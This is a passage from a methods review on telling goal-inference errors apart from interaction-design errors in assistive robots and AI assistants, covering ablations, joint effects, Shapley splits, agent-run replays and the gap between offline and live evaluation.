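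People took in responses faster when they hadn't asked for them. Pu and colleagues suggest this may be because the help suited what people were doing at the time. These responses may also have been easier to read, because many of the messages sent after a finished block of code only acknowledged the code and offered more help, whereas a user who asks a question usually needs a full answer. The statistical test treated 857 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 18 people, so the difference in speed is less certain than its p-value suggests.

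The comparison between requested and unrequested help does not hold the inference fixed, even though the model is the same. Users state a goal when they type a request, but an assistant that steps in after 30 seconds of inactivity has to guess what they want and whether they want help at all. It often guessed badly. The designers had taken inactivity as a sign of low mental effort, but participants said they were usually thinking hard during these pauses. Some wrote comments as notes to themselves, which the assistant treated as instructions, and some selected code out of habit to focus on it.

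Treating a private note as an instruction is an inference error, while interrupting someone who is thinking is an interaction-design error. Pu and colleagues counted both as disruptions, which they recorded whenever a user turned to the assistant's unprompted action, found it unhelpful and dismissed or undid it. Of 398 unprompted actions, users took up 212, ignored 138 and found 48 disruptive. We can't tell from this count how many of the 48 came from a wrong guess.

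The two versions that offered unasked help are better matched because the same events triggered the help in both, but the assistant still didn't have identical evidence. When a user opened a conversation on a particular line, the assistant learned which part of the code the question was about. If the third version was less disruptive, this could be because users saw what the assistant was doing or because the assistant better understood what they meant. A fourth version with the moving cursor but without the local conversations would help separate these explanations.

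### What a shared view changes

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested the effect of this difference in evidence in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. They paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve picture puzzles by text chat. One partner, the Helper, saw the finished pattern and gave instructions. The other, the Worker, had to pick the right four pieces from 24 similar-looking ones and put them in place. The person was the Helper in half of the pairs, and the model was the Helper in the rest. Half of the Helpers also received a picture of the Worker's board after each message from the Worker, while the other half had only the chat.

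Pairs matched the pattern exactly more often when the Helper could see the board (p < 0.001), but the number of words they used did not differ significantly. When the Helper could not see the board, pairs asked and corrected less, though Poelitz and colleagues had expected them to do more of both to compensate, as pairs of people had done in earlier experiments. When the person was the Helper and could not see the board, the person corrected less and the model asked for clarification less. Most messages simply accepted what the other had said.

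Only the Helper received the picture, so its effect on the inference depended on the model's role. When the model was the Worker, it had to work out from the chat which piece the person meant and where it should go. The picture affected this inference only by changing what the person wrote. A person who saw a wrong piece on the board could say so, which gave the model better evidence, but a person without the picture had no reason to object, and the mistake stayed on the board. When the model was the Helper, it already knew the pattern, and the picture showed the model what the person had done. Without the picture, when one participant asked whether a piece was right, the model replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next piece.

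The shared view gave one side more information, so the better results do not prove that the model became a more skilful partner. It may have used the information no better than before. Some faults also seem to have persisted. In one shared-view conversation, a person told the model to rotate a piece, and had to give the same correction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, and that other models or instructions may lead to different behaviour.

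The interface also changed the language people used. When the model was the Worker, it mentioned the code numbers of the pieces, which it needed to move them. Some people then began to write "put ID0 on 0,0" instead of describing the pattern. A code number is much harder to misunderstand than "the pink one with stripes", so an interface that displays these numbers could reduce inference errors without changing the model.

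### The same algorithm with a different accuracy

An interface ablation keeps the goal-inference algorithm fixed, but in all these cases the algorithm's accuracy can still change, because it depends on users' input, which the interface influences. Dragan and Srinivasa had already found goals easier to predict under timid help. In the grasping study, one user who liked the policy version let the robot do most of the work and gave only small corrections. In all three trials with that version, this user never steered in one of the three dimensions, because the robot's help already moved the arm towards all the objects in that dimension. The predictor is built on the assumption that people steer as if they had no help, and an idle joystick gives it no information about the goal.

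In the two-cup example, one push raised the belief in A to 0.8. Three such pushes would raise it to 64/65, or about 0.98, if each is independent evidence. If one interface leads users to push three times before the robot commits and another leads them to push once, a robot using the same Bayes' rule will infer the wrong cup about one time in 65 with the first and one time in five with the second.

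This can reverse the result of a comparison. For example, two robot arms could have the same predictor and each be tested on 100 trials, but one waits for several pushes before it starts moving, while the other starts after one.

| | Right guesses | Success after a right guess | Success after a wrong guess | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious arm | 90 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85 |
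| Eager arm | 60 | 57 of 60 (95%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 77 |

The eager arm does better after both right and wrong guesses, but it does worse overall because it guesses wrong four times as often. Someone choosing which arm to install should take the cautious one, since the eager design does lose evidence. But the totals would mislead anyone trying to repair the eager arm, because they make its way of moving look clumsy. A better repair would keep the movement and find another source of evidence, such as a quick question at the start. Even the percentages in the middle columns should be read carefully, because the trials with wrong guesses may also have been harder.

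To detect such a change in accuracy, researchers need a record of the true goal that does not depend on the assistant. In the feeding study, users said aloud which bite they wanted before each trial, except in trials with full autonomy. Javdani and colleagues used these statements to judge whether each trial had succeeded. Researchers could also use them to check whether the predictor was equally accurate with blend and with policy. Comparing times, effort and ratings cannot show this.

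Researchers should also log the probability of every goal throughout the trial and when the assistant first acts on those probabilities. The final guess is not enough, because almost any predictor will identify the right bite once the fork is above it, and the policy version never produces a single guess. For a robot, the log should separately record the user's raw commands, the movements decoded from them, the robot's own contribution and the arm's position. For a chatbot or programming assistant, it should include everything the model received and everything the user could see at each turn.

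With these records, researchers can compare the probability assigned to the true goal under the two interfaces, both when the assistant acts and after the same number of user commands. If the eager arm is less accurate when it acts but just as accurate after three pushes, its users are giving normal evidence, but the arm acts before receiving enough of it. If it is still less accurate after three pushes, the pushes have become less informative, as they did when the learned joystick mapping no longer let users choose the other cup.

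A language model usually has no list of probabilities to log. Researchers could ask it to write down its guess before each action, out of the user's sight, but writing the guess may change what it does next. The puzzles allow a simpler check, because Poelitz and colleagues logged every message and move and the target pattern is known. When the model is the Worker, researchers can compare its first placement of each piece, made before the person can correct it, with the target. If first placements are equally accurate with and without the shared view and only the final boards differ, the view helped people repair wrong guesses. If first placements also improve, the view changed the instructions enough to prevent some wrong guesses. But with only ten people in each combination of role and view, finding no difference in accuracy would be weak evidence that there was none.

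## Dividing a shortfall between the two causes

Researchers can repair an assistant's inference by giving it the true goal, and its interaction by redesigning how it helps. If an assistant has both faults, measuring how much of the shortfall each one explains requires testing it with neither repair, with each repair alone, and with both. In this invented example, each number is the share of sessions that succeed.

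| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred goals | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| True goals | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The two repairs together raise success from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. If researchers supply the true goals first, success rises to 0.60, and the new design then raises it to 0.90, so the goals get credit for 0.20 and the design for 0.30. If they change the design first, success rises to 0.50, and supplying the goals then raises it to 0.90, so the design gets 0.10 and the goals get 0.40. Depending on the order, bad inference appears to be either a smaller problem than bad design or one four times as large.

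The credit shifts because the repairs work better together than apart. True goals alone add 0.20 and the new design alone adds 0.10, which would bring success to 0.70 if the gains simply added up. The remaining 0.20 is the joint effect:

0.90 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.20

Whichever repair is made second is credited with the whole improvement. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, make the same point about language-model agents, where a change often affects both the rule that decides when to act and what happens afterwards. Their review includes 33 comparisons that measured finished tasks, and only nine of these documented that what happens after the decision had stayed the same.

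### Averaging the two orders

A common remedy is to average over the orders. The goals then get (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 and the design gets (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to share a team's winnings among its members. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it to economists, whose decompositions have the same problem with order. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to language-model agents with four modules. They run all 16 combinations of each module's default model and the model under test, then average each module's contribution over every possible order of replacement.

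The Shapley shares always add up to the whole gain and don't depend on the order of the repairs, because they give each repair half of the joint effect. Nothing in the four numbers supports that equal split. The extra 0.20 appears only when both repairs are in place, so there is no meaningful way to divide it between them.

The useful number depends on the decision. A team that can make only one repair should compare the 0.20 gain from better inference with the 0.10 gain from the new design. A team that has already installed the new design can gain up to 0.40 from better inference. Neither team would gain the 0.30 that the Shapley value assigns to the goals. The share of the loss that the true list recovered on IntentFlux also applies to one particular assistant, and a redesigned assistant might have benefited more or less from the same list.

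The joint effect can also be negative. Supplying the true goal would help a robot arm less if it already hands back control when its guess looks doubtful, and more if it takes over anyway. If the old design ignores the robot's belief, supplying the true goal changes nothing until the design changes too.

Whether there is a joint effect can depend on whether success rates are compared by subtraction or by ratio. Suppose that success with both repairs had been 0.75. Subtraction would give a joint effect of 0.05. But true goals alone multiply success by 1.5 and the new design alone multiplies it by 1.25, and 0.40 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 0.75, so comparing ratios would give no joint effect.

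### Failures that need both repairs

It is tempting to read the joint effect as the share of sessions that failed for two reasons at once. To see what it does measure, assume that no repair ever spoils a session that would have succeeded without it. A session that needs both repairs succeeds only in the last of the four conditions, so it adds one to the joint effect. A session that either repair would rescue succeeds in three conditions, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so it subtracts one. All other sessions cancel out. Therefore

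joint effect = share that need both repairs − share that either repair alone would rescue

Many different mixes of sessions can produce the same averages. Each column below describes 100 sessions and produces exactly the four success rates in the example.

| What the session needs in order to succeed | One possible mix | Another possible mix |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40 | 40 |
| The true goal, and the new design would not do | 20 | 10 |
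| The new design, and the true goal would not do | 10 | 0 |
| Either repair | 0 | 10 |
| Both repairs | 20 | 30 |
| Something else | 10 | 10 |

Sixty sessions fail before any repair. In the left column, 30 of them have a single cause, meaning that one repair fixes them and the other does not. In the right column, only 10 do. We can't tell from the four averages which column is correct.

A joint effect near zero is just as ambiguous. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store notes from earlier conversations. They planted a false statement in one of the assistant's replies and controlled whether it entered the assistant's memory, influenced the user's next question, or did both or neither. When they then tested repairs, correcting the question removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both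 removed 98.3%.

The separate reductions add up to 97.7%, so the joint effect is only 0.6 percentage points. Perhaps hardly any error needed both repairs, but it is also possible that about 28% needed both and that either repair alone would have removed about 27%. This assumes that the percentages are shares of individual errors and that neither repair causes new ones.

The assumption that repairs never spoil a success can also fail. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a program that diagnoses and repairs faults in an assistant's memory. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, so 138 answers changed for a net gain of 50. The program had to find the faults by itself, and some of its repairs were probably wrong. Giving the assistant the true goal is a more reliable repair, but even a correct repair can do harm if the rest of the system relies on the old mistake.

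### A captioning system repaired by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found such cases in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what it detected in the picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranker chose the caption that fitted best. For 1,000 images, Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers to correct the output of each step, fed the corrections back into the system, and had other workers judge the final captions.

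| Step repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but repairing the ranker helped more. Workers who chose among the ranker's ten best captions could often avoid a mistake that the detector or the language model had made, so the larger gain doesn't mean that the ranker had caused most of the failures. As with the takeover threshold in the two-cup example, a repair can work at a different point in the chain from the error.

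The separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the three repairs together gained 29.1, so on average the repairs hardly depended on one another. But errors within an individual caption could be linked. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had given the word a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Nushi and colleagues call such errors entangled, because each step contributes to the error and their shares cannot be separated.

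In another case, a correct repair made the caption worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers corrected the list, the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead. Repairing only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop could be due to chance, but Nushi and colleagues attributed it to the same mechanism. Given the right activity, the language model sometimes produced nonsense, such as a woman "holding an office".

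An assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose a robot often guesses the wrong cup, so its designer makes it approach a point between the cups until the user steers it. If the robot now receives the true goal but still approaches that point, users may still have to correct it. The true goal helps only after the designer removes this precaution, which the goal has made unnecessary. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of repairs to detect such dependence, but their main results cover only single repairs and the full set. Without results for pairs of repairs, nobody can calculate the Shapley value of each step or tell which two steps depended on each other.

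### Repairing the same run in several ways

To find out what a particular session needs, researchers have to repeat it under all four conditions. A person would remember the earlier attempts, but researchers can replay a recorded run of a language-model agent with one step changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this, then reruns the later steps or predicts the outcome when it can't rerun them. It found a working repair for 42.7% of failed runs. The others may include runs that needed two repairs at once, which changing one step at a time cannot find.

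A successful repair is also weak evidence that the repaired part alone caused the failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests agents that navigate by sight and written instructions, and attributes each failure to perception, memory, planning or decision. Replacing that part's output with the expected output repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures, depending on the part. The repair was therefore sufficient in most cases, but correcting a different part might have worked as well.

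*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also tests pairs of repairs. In one experiment, four copies of a small language model worked together on arithmetic problems, and Li and colleagues corrupted the numbers that one or two of the copies passed on. They then restored the original messages, singly and in pairs. Restoring one message at a time identified none of the eight cases that needed two repairs. Testing pairs as well identified all eight, and a method that used the order of the messages to rule out some pairs needed about half as many model calls as an exhaustive search.

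The Shapley value cannot make this distinction within a single failure, because each message gets 0.5 whether both need repair or either repair is enough. In a larger set of simulated workflows, Li and colleagues tried repairing the two messages with the highest Shapley values. This was right whenever the failure needed both repairs, but it also repaired both when one would have been enough. The joint effect does separate the cases, since it is 1 when both repairs are needed and −1 when either is enough. But Li and colleagues planted the faults and kept the correct messages, so they always had a perfect repair, which researchers rarely have for a natural failure.

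Chance is a further problem, because a language model may act differently each time. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed tasks unchanged and got the same failure only 68% of the time. In one of the systems tested in *MASIF* (2026), replaying failed runs from a chosen step without any repair turned 42.1% of them into successes, and repairing the step brought no clear further benefit. Without the unrepaired replays, all of these successes would have seemed to come from the repair.

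A session often has no fixed type, only a probability of success under each condition. Consider a session that has a 50% chance of success whatever the researchers do. If they run it once in each of the four conditions, there is a one in 16 chance that it will appear to need both repairs, and the same chance that it will appear to need just one, with either sufficing. So one in eight such sessions would seem to provide evidence about the two causes, even though neither repair has any effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by running each condition several times.

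Copying a run's files is not always enough to replay it exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in a test environment whose tools failed at random. The copied files were identical to the originals, but the restored runs differed from the original ones in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all the runs matched. A fixed program played the agent, and the final result was the same in every run, so the experiment does not show how often such differences would mislead a study of real agents.

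The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. If a robot learns the true goal only after it has moved the arm to the wrong cup, it still has to move back. A replay from that moment measures only the harm that the correction can still prevent. To measure all the harm from the wrong guess, researchers must start the replay before the error.

### How many sessions a joint effect needs

Joint effects are also hard to measure precisely, because the uncertainty of all four averages accumulates. With n independent sessions in each condition, the standard error in the invented example is

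√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n]

For n = 100, the standard error is √(0.82 / 100), or about 0.09. The 95% interval around the joint effect of 0.20 runs from about 0.02 to 0.38, so after 400 sessions the joint effect could still be close to zero or about three quarters of the whole gain. If its true value is 0.20, a study of this size has roughly a 40% chance of finding no significant joint effect. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 sessions in total.

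The Shapley value has half the standard error, so the goals' share of 0.30 has an interval from about 0.21 to 0.39. A study can therefore report a fairly precise split even when its estimate of how much of the gain depends on having both repairs is very imprecise.

With eight users, Dragan and Srinivasa could not establish the joint effect they had predicted, and such effects are hard to establish in large automated studies too. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, such as planning, memory and tool use, in a language-model agent that answered 100 questions with each combination. Liu estimated a joint effect of three components at 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and presents it as exploratory. A formula without joint effects explained 92% of the variation between the 32 average scores.

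The same experiment shows how an average over orders can mislead a designer. Reflection, a step in which the agent reviews its own work, had a slightly positive Shapley value (0.004), but adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repetitions (p = 0.008). Tools alone were the best choice on those questions. The agent used a small model, and a larger one from the same family did better with reflection.

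Every further cause doubles the number of conditions. To include execution errors, researchers would need a version of the robot that never drops anything, and would have to test it with and without each of the other two repairs, for eight conditions in total. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) illustrates the problem with skipping some conditions. It reports an experiment that changed three texts an agent reads: its policy, its tool descriptions and its error messages. The experiment tested each change alone and all three together, but no pairs. The effects were not additive, and the design could not show which combinations were responsible.

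With simulated users, researchers can run the same 100 sessions in all four conditions. If outcomes involve no randomness and no repair turns a success into a failure, each session contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the joint effect. The standard error then falls from 0.09 to 0.04 for the left-hand mix of sessions in the earlier table and to 0.06 for the right-hand one. Researchers can also count the sessions that need both repairs, which they couldn't do with four separate groups of sessions.

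## Testing goal inference on its own

Researchers can test goal inference separately, instead of repairing or replaying a whole assistant and then working out how much of the result is due to the inference. They can record people doing tasks, run the inference on the recordings and count how often it finds each person's goal. They can also plug several inference methods into the same planner and compare how much help each combination gives. Recordings give every method the same evidence, which an interface ablation can't guarantee, but they don't show how people would react to the assistant's guesses.

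### Guessing from recorded steering

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested goal inference on recordings and then tried the complete system with people. The system assists someone who is steering a two-armed robot on wheels. In the background, GPT-4o looks at the camera image and lists what the user might want, such as picking up a jar or going to a door. It then uses recent images of the robot's movement to choose the most likely option. Several copies make this choice in parallel, and the robot offers help only if enough of them agree. The user presses a key to accept or reject the offer, and if they accept, the robot does that step by itself.

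For the offline test, Liu, Shah and colleagues collected recordings of users steering the robot in each step of three tasks. A guess counted as correct only if it named both the skill, such as pouring, and the object. CASPER beat two older methods, HAT and RBII. HAT infers the goal from the robot's distance to each object. RBII applies Bayes' rule to these distances over time, and a second version also uses the joystick commands. In one recording, the gripper moved closer to a box of sweetener as a user was about to pour pasta. The older methods inferred that the pasta was going into the box, while CASPER chose the pan.

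Longer recordings made CASPER more accurate. Liu, Shah and colleagues varied the length from 4 to 140 time steps and found little improvement beyond 100, so they used 100 in the live study. When they removed the agreement check, a larger share of CASPER's predictions were wrong at every length.

That share leaves out the times when CASPER made no prediction. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions without the check and gets 30 wrong, but makes 50 with the check and gets 5 wrong. The error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the user gets no offer half the time. A check that blocked nearly every prediction could have an even lower error rate. To judge whether the check is worth having, researchers also need to know how often it withholds a correct guess and how long users then wait. The live study kept the check on throughout, so it doesn't show whether users would have been worse off without it.

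### From the recordings to 13 users

Thirteen people then did the three tasks with each method and by manual control. They had to fetch pasta from a shelf and pour it, carry a toy to another room, and open several kinds of door.

| Method | Success, all tasks | Success, shelf | Success, doors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 76.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 256.0 s |
| HAT | 40.3% | 8.3% | 75.0% | 248.0 s |
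| RBII | 45.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 218.5 s |

HAT and RBII were built only for grasping, so Liu, Shah and colleagues gave them the skill that CASPER had predicted and let them choose only the target. All three methods used the same software to carry out a skill. The gap of more than 40 points therefore comes mainly from HAT and RBII choosing the wrong object, though the methods may also have differed in when they offered help. If HAT and RBII had also chosen the skill, they would probably have done even worse.

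The offline test correctly predicted that CASPER would come first. It could not have predicted that both older methods would do worse than no help, because no accuracy score corresponds to manual control. Accuracy on single steps also does not translate directly into success on a whole task. In the five-step toy task, a method that is right 80% of the time would get every step right at the first attempt in only about 33% of sessions (0.8⁵). The success rate could be much higher, because a user who can reject a wrong offer and keep steering may still finish.

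Some failures in live use were not inference errors. One participant said that the robot knew their goal but sometimes failed to finish the task and ended up in a position that made it harder to control. Such a case would count as a success in an offline test of inference.

Liu, Shah and colleagues also used the offline scores to decide what to test live. The two versions of RBII had similar average accuracy on the recordings, so they tested only the version without joystick commands with people. That choice assumes that similar scores on recordings mean similar performance in use. But getting help can change how people use the joystick, so the version that used joystick commands could have done better or worse in the live study.

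A later test suggests that CASPER's accuracy depends on the setting. Fu and colleagues compared it with their own method on a tabletop robot arm with 12 users. They gave both systems the same library of skills and ran both on the language model GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o. CASPER often inferred the wrong task, and users had to override it until it found the right one. Some said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The robot, the tasks and the language model had all changed, so it is unclear which caused the errors. Fu and colleagues may also have put less work into tuning CASPER than into tuning their own method.

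### Changing the inference and keeping the planner

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the second design in a simulated household. A language model observed a resident and proposed several possible goals, each with a probability. NOPA's planner then used these to choose how to help, looking for steps that would be useful under many goals. Only the model changed between conditions, so any difference in how much time the resident saved should come from the inference.

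The paper's own method, MindZero, trains small language models without using data on anyone's true goal. A model is rewarded for proposing goals that are plausible and make the resident's actions likely, and for keeping several possibilities open. The plausibility requirement prevents the model from listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, which would explain almost any action.

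Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested the models on 600 questions about a person searching for something at home. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Speedup with the same planner |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | – | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 17.7% |
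| MindZero, from Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 19.1% |
| MindZero, from Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 17.4% |
| MindZero, from Llama-3.2-3B | 77.8% | 4.3% |

Training raised Qwen3-4B's speedup from 2.3% to 19.1% with the same planner, so better inference was enough to make the help useful. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not test a helper that knew the true goal, so the table does not show how much more speedup better inference could add.

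The two columns rank the models differently. GPT-5.2 answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B but saved the resident less time. The model trained from Llama-3.2-3B scored best on the questions but was nearly useless as a helper. That case is less clear, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained separate versions for the questions and for helping. The helping version first had to learn the output format from another model's mediocre guesses, and the researchers suspect that it also learned to make mediocre guesses.

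In a simpler simulation, a grid on which a person puts two coloured blocks together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up, even though Gemini-3-Flash had answered 68% of the questions about this grid correctly. MindZero reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% there, but that comparison is less fair because only MindZero's instructions included the rule that the person always fetches the nearer block first.

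Twelve students then took the resident's role in four household tasks. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7% with the MindZero version and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. MindZero did better than the untrained model on all four tasks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues call its performance comparable to Gemini-3-Flash's because the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). But their standard errors match a calculation from just four task averages, and a test with so little data could miss a sizeable difference.

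This design measures how much an inference method helps one particular planner. NOPA's planner can use a list of possible goals, so it works better with a model that keeps several open. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a version that proposed only its single best guess, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. A planner that always pursues the likeliest goal would gain less from the list, so the models might rank differently with that planner. The evidence can also differ between conditions, as in an interface ablation, because the resident reacts to what the helper does.

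### Which measure answers which question

The accuracy of the final guess measures whether a method can recognise a goal once it has seen everything. That is enough for sorting recordings by goal, but a helper has to infer the goal while there is still work to do, so accuracy over time is a better measure for helpers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues plotted it against progress in the task. In the grid simulation, most models stayed inaccurate until near the end, when a correct guess could save hardly any steps. Researchers should also record how often the guess changes, since a helper that switches between two goals may complete neither.

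If the assistant acts only above a certain belief, calibration matters too. A predictor is calibrated if the goals to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be right 80% of the time. Imagine two predictors that each choose the right cup in 80 of 100 trials, one always with a belief of 0.8 and the other always with 0.99. Their accuracy is the same. Suppose a wrong takeover is again five times as bad as a right one is good, which puts the threshold at 5/6. With the first predictor the robot never takes over. With the second it always does, and if a right takeover is worth 1, the average result is

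0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

so the user would be better off without help. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed the reward for keeping several goals open, which is meant to prevent such overconfidence, MindZero's speedup fell to 5.2%. Calibration isn't sufficient, though. A predictor that always gives each of two equally popular cups a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and tells the robot nothing.

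None of these measures reflects how serious a wrong guess is. Pouring the pasta into the wrong pan is a nuisance, while pouring it into the sweetener ruins both, yet each counts as one error. To choose between two methods for a real assistant, researchers should weight each error by its consequences. Those depend on the assistance policy, so the weighted score no longer measures inference alone. CASPER's users had to approve each guess, so a wrong one meant an interruption and a key press. A robot that acted on the same guess without asking could have spilled the pasta.

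### People steer differently when they have help

A goal-inference score measured on recordings applies to live use only if people behave the same way in both settings. Methods that infer goals from steering often assume that they do. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which presents a method for shared control of navigation, assumes that assistance doesn't change the user's behaviour and lists this assumption among its limitations.

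Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested the assumption with a computer game in which 24 people steered a fast, spiked ball to pop drifting bubbles. Each person played under three conditions:

- Under direct control, the ball followed the arrow keys.
- With assistance, its movement was the average of the person's command and the computer's.
- With guided autonomy, the computer did all the steering, and the keys only influenced its belief about which bubble the person wanted.

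People popped more bubbles at each higher level of help, and they described different strategies. Under direct control, many lined up bubbles or worked along the edges. With assistance, they aimed roughly at a cluster and left the precise movement to the computer. With guided autonomy, 18 of the 24 mentioned following the robot, and 10 described pressing keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses supported these descriptions, since people changed direction most under direct control and least under guided autonomy. Some of that difference would have appeared even if people had kept the same strategy, because the ball ended up in different places, but this can't explain why people chose to press keys at random.

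In a second experiment, the help worked against the user. Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and asked 30 people to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance had no information about the cups and pulled the arm towards three arbitrary points around them. With control shared equally, people still got a cup in 42 of 120 trials. After four trials, those who had struggled moved to an easier setting, where the arm was slower and their own commands counted for more. They succeeded in 61 of 64 trials in that setting. Everyone got a cup at least once.

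People who succeed against such a pull produce commands that would mislead a predictor trained on unassisted steering. If the robot pulls the arm to the left of the cup, the user has to keep pushing right to hold it directly above the cup. These commands resemble those of someone steering toward an object farther to the right. Some participants also moved the arm about at the start to see how it responded, with no goal for a predictor to infer. The tasks were short and simple, and Aronson and Short acknowledge that people may adapt less when the task is harder.

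Their mathematical follow-up, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), identifies a fault that many recordings would not reveal. If each push favours cup A by four to one, the odds after ten pushes are about a million to one. A user who then switches to cup B must make ten equally clear pushes towards it just to bring the odds back to even. The predictor would still score extremely well on recordings where everyone keeps one goal from start to finish. Aronson and Short propose letting old evidence fade, which limits how extreme the odds can become.

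Live performance can also be better than the recordings suggest. Research on artificial limbs controlled by electrical signals from the user's muscles has found this, although these systems decode movements rather than goals. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* describes an experiment in which three algorithms had different accuracy on recordings but worked about equally well live, and the two kinds of score were only weakly related. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that some people controlled the device well even though its performance on their recordings was below 40%. They could see its mistakes and correct them. *The Need to Work Arm in Arm* cites an opposite case, in which accuracy on recordings was high but people completed up to 30% fewer tasks.

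How much users change their behavior depends on the assistance policy. CASPER's users had full control until they accepted an offer, so the robot did not counter their steering while it gathered evidence. They probably steered more like unassisted users than people who share control continuously do. They could still have learned to stop and wait for an offer, which would have given CASPER less evidence of their goals.

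### Three pushes and three nudges

Suppose a researcher records people who steer the arm to cup A or cup B without help. Each cup is equally popular, and each push points towards the wanted cup 80% of the time. The predictor uses the first three pushes and treats each as four-to-one evidence, which is correct for these people. It chooses the cup that at least two of the three pushes favour, so on the recordings it is right in

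0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. It is also perfectly calibrated. When two pushes favour one cup and the third favours the other, the predictor gives a belief of 0.8, and it is right 80% of the time.

The researcher now installs it in an arm that moves forward by itself. People no longer have to steer all the way, so they only nudge the arm when something looks wrong. Someone who wants A may nudge towards B because the arm has swung too far. Say that a nudge points towards the wanted cup only 60% of the time. After three nudges, the predictor is right in

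0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65% of cases. It still treats each nudge as four-to-one evidence, so its belief is always at least 0.8, and a robot with a threshold of 0.75 takes over every time. More than a third of these takeovers go to the wrong cup.

The choice between two methods can also change. Suppose a second predictor ignores the joystick, guesses from the objects on the table, and is right 75% of the time with or without help. It is 15 points less accurate than the first predictor on the recordings, but 10 points more accurate in use.

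### What fresh recordings repair

The researcher could record people again with the help switched on and adjust the predictor to match. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* argues for such data in prosthetics, because recordings made without live control leave out how people behave while using the device for a task. In the cup example, the adjusted predictor treats each nudge as only three-to-two evidence. It gives the favored cup a probability of 0.77 after three nudges that agree, and 0.6 after a split of two to one. Both probabilities are now correct. With the same threshold of 0.75, the robot takes over only when all three nudges agree, which happens 28% of the time, and it then picks the right cup 77% of the time.

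Fresh data has fixed the calibration, but the best guess after three nudges is still right only 65% of the time. The nudges carry less information than the pushes did, and no adjustment to the predictor can recover what is missing. If the nudges are independent, the predictor would need about 40 of them to be as accurate as it was after three pushes. A designer who wants to reach that accuracy with fewer nudges has to find other evidence or change the help so that people steer more clearly.

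The new recordings may also go out of date as soon as the researcher uses them to adjust the robot. The robot then takes over less often, so people may go back to firm pushes, and the predictor will underestimate how much each push reveals. The researcher can record, adjust and record again, but the process may not settle. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), the robot instead estimates the person's current behavior during use.

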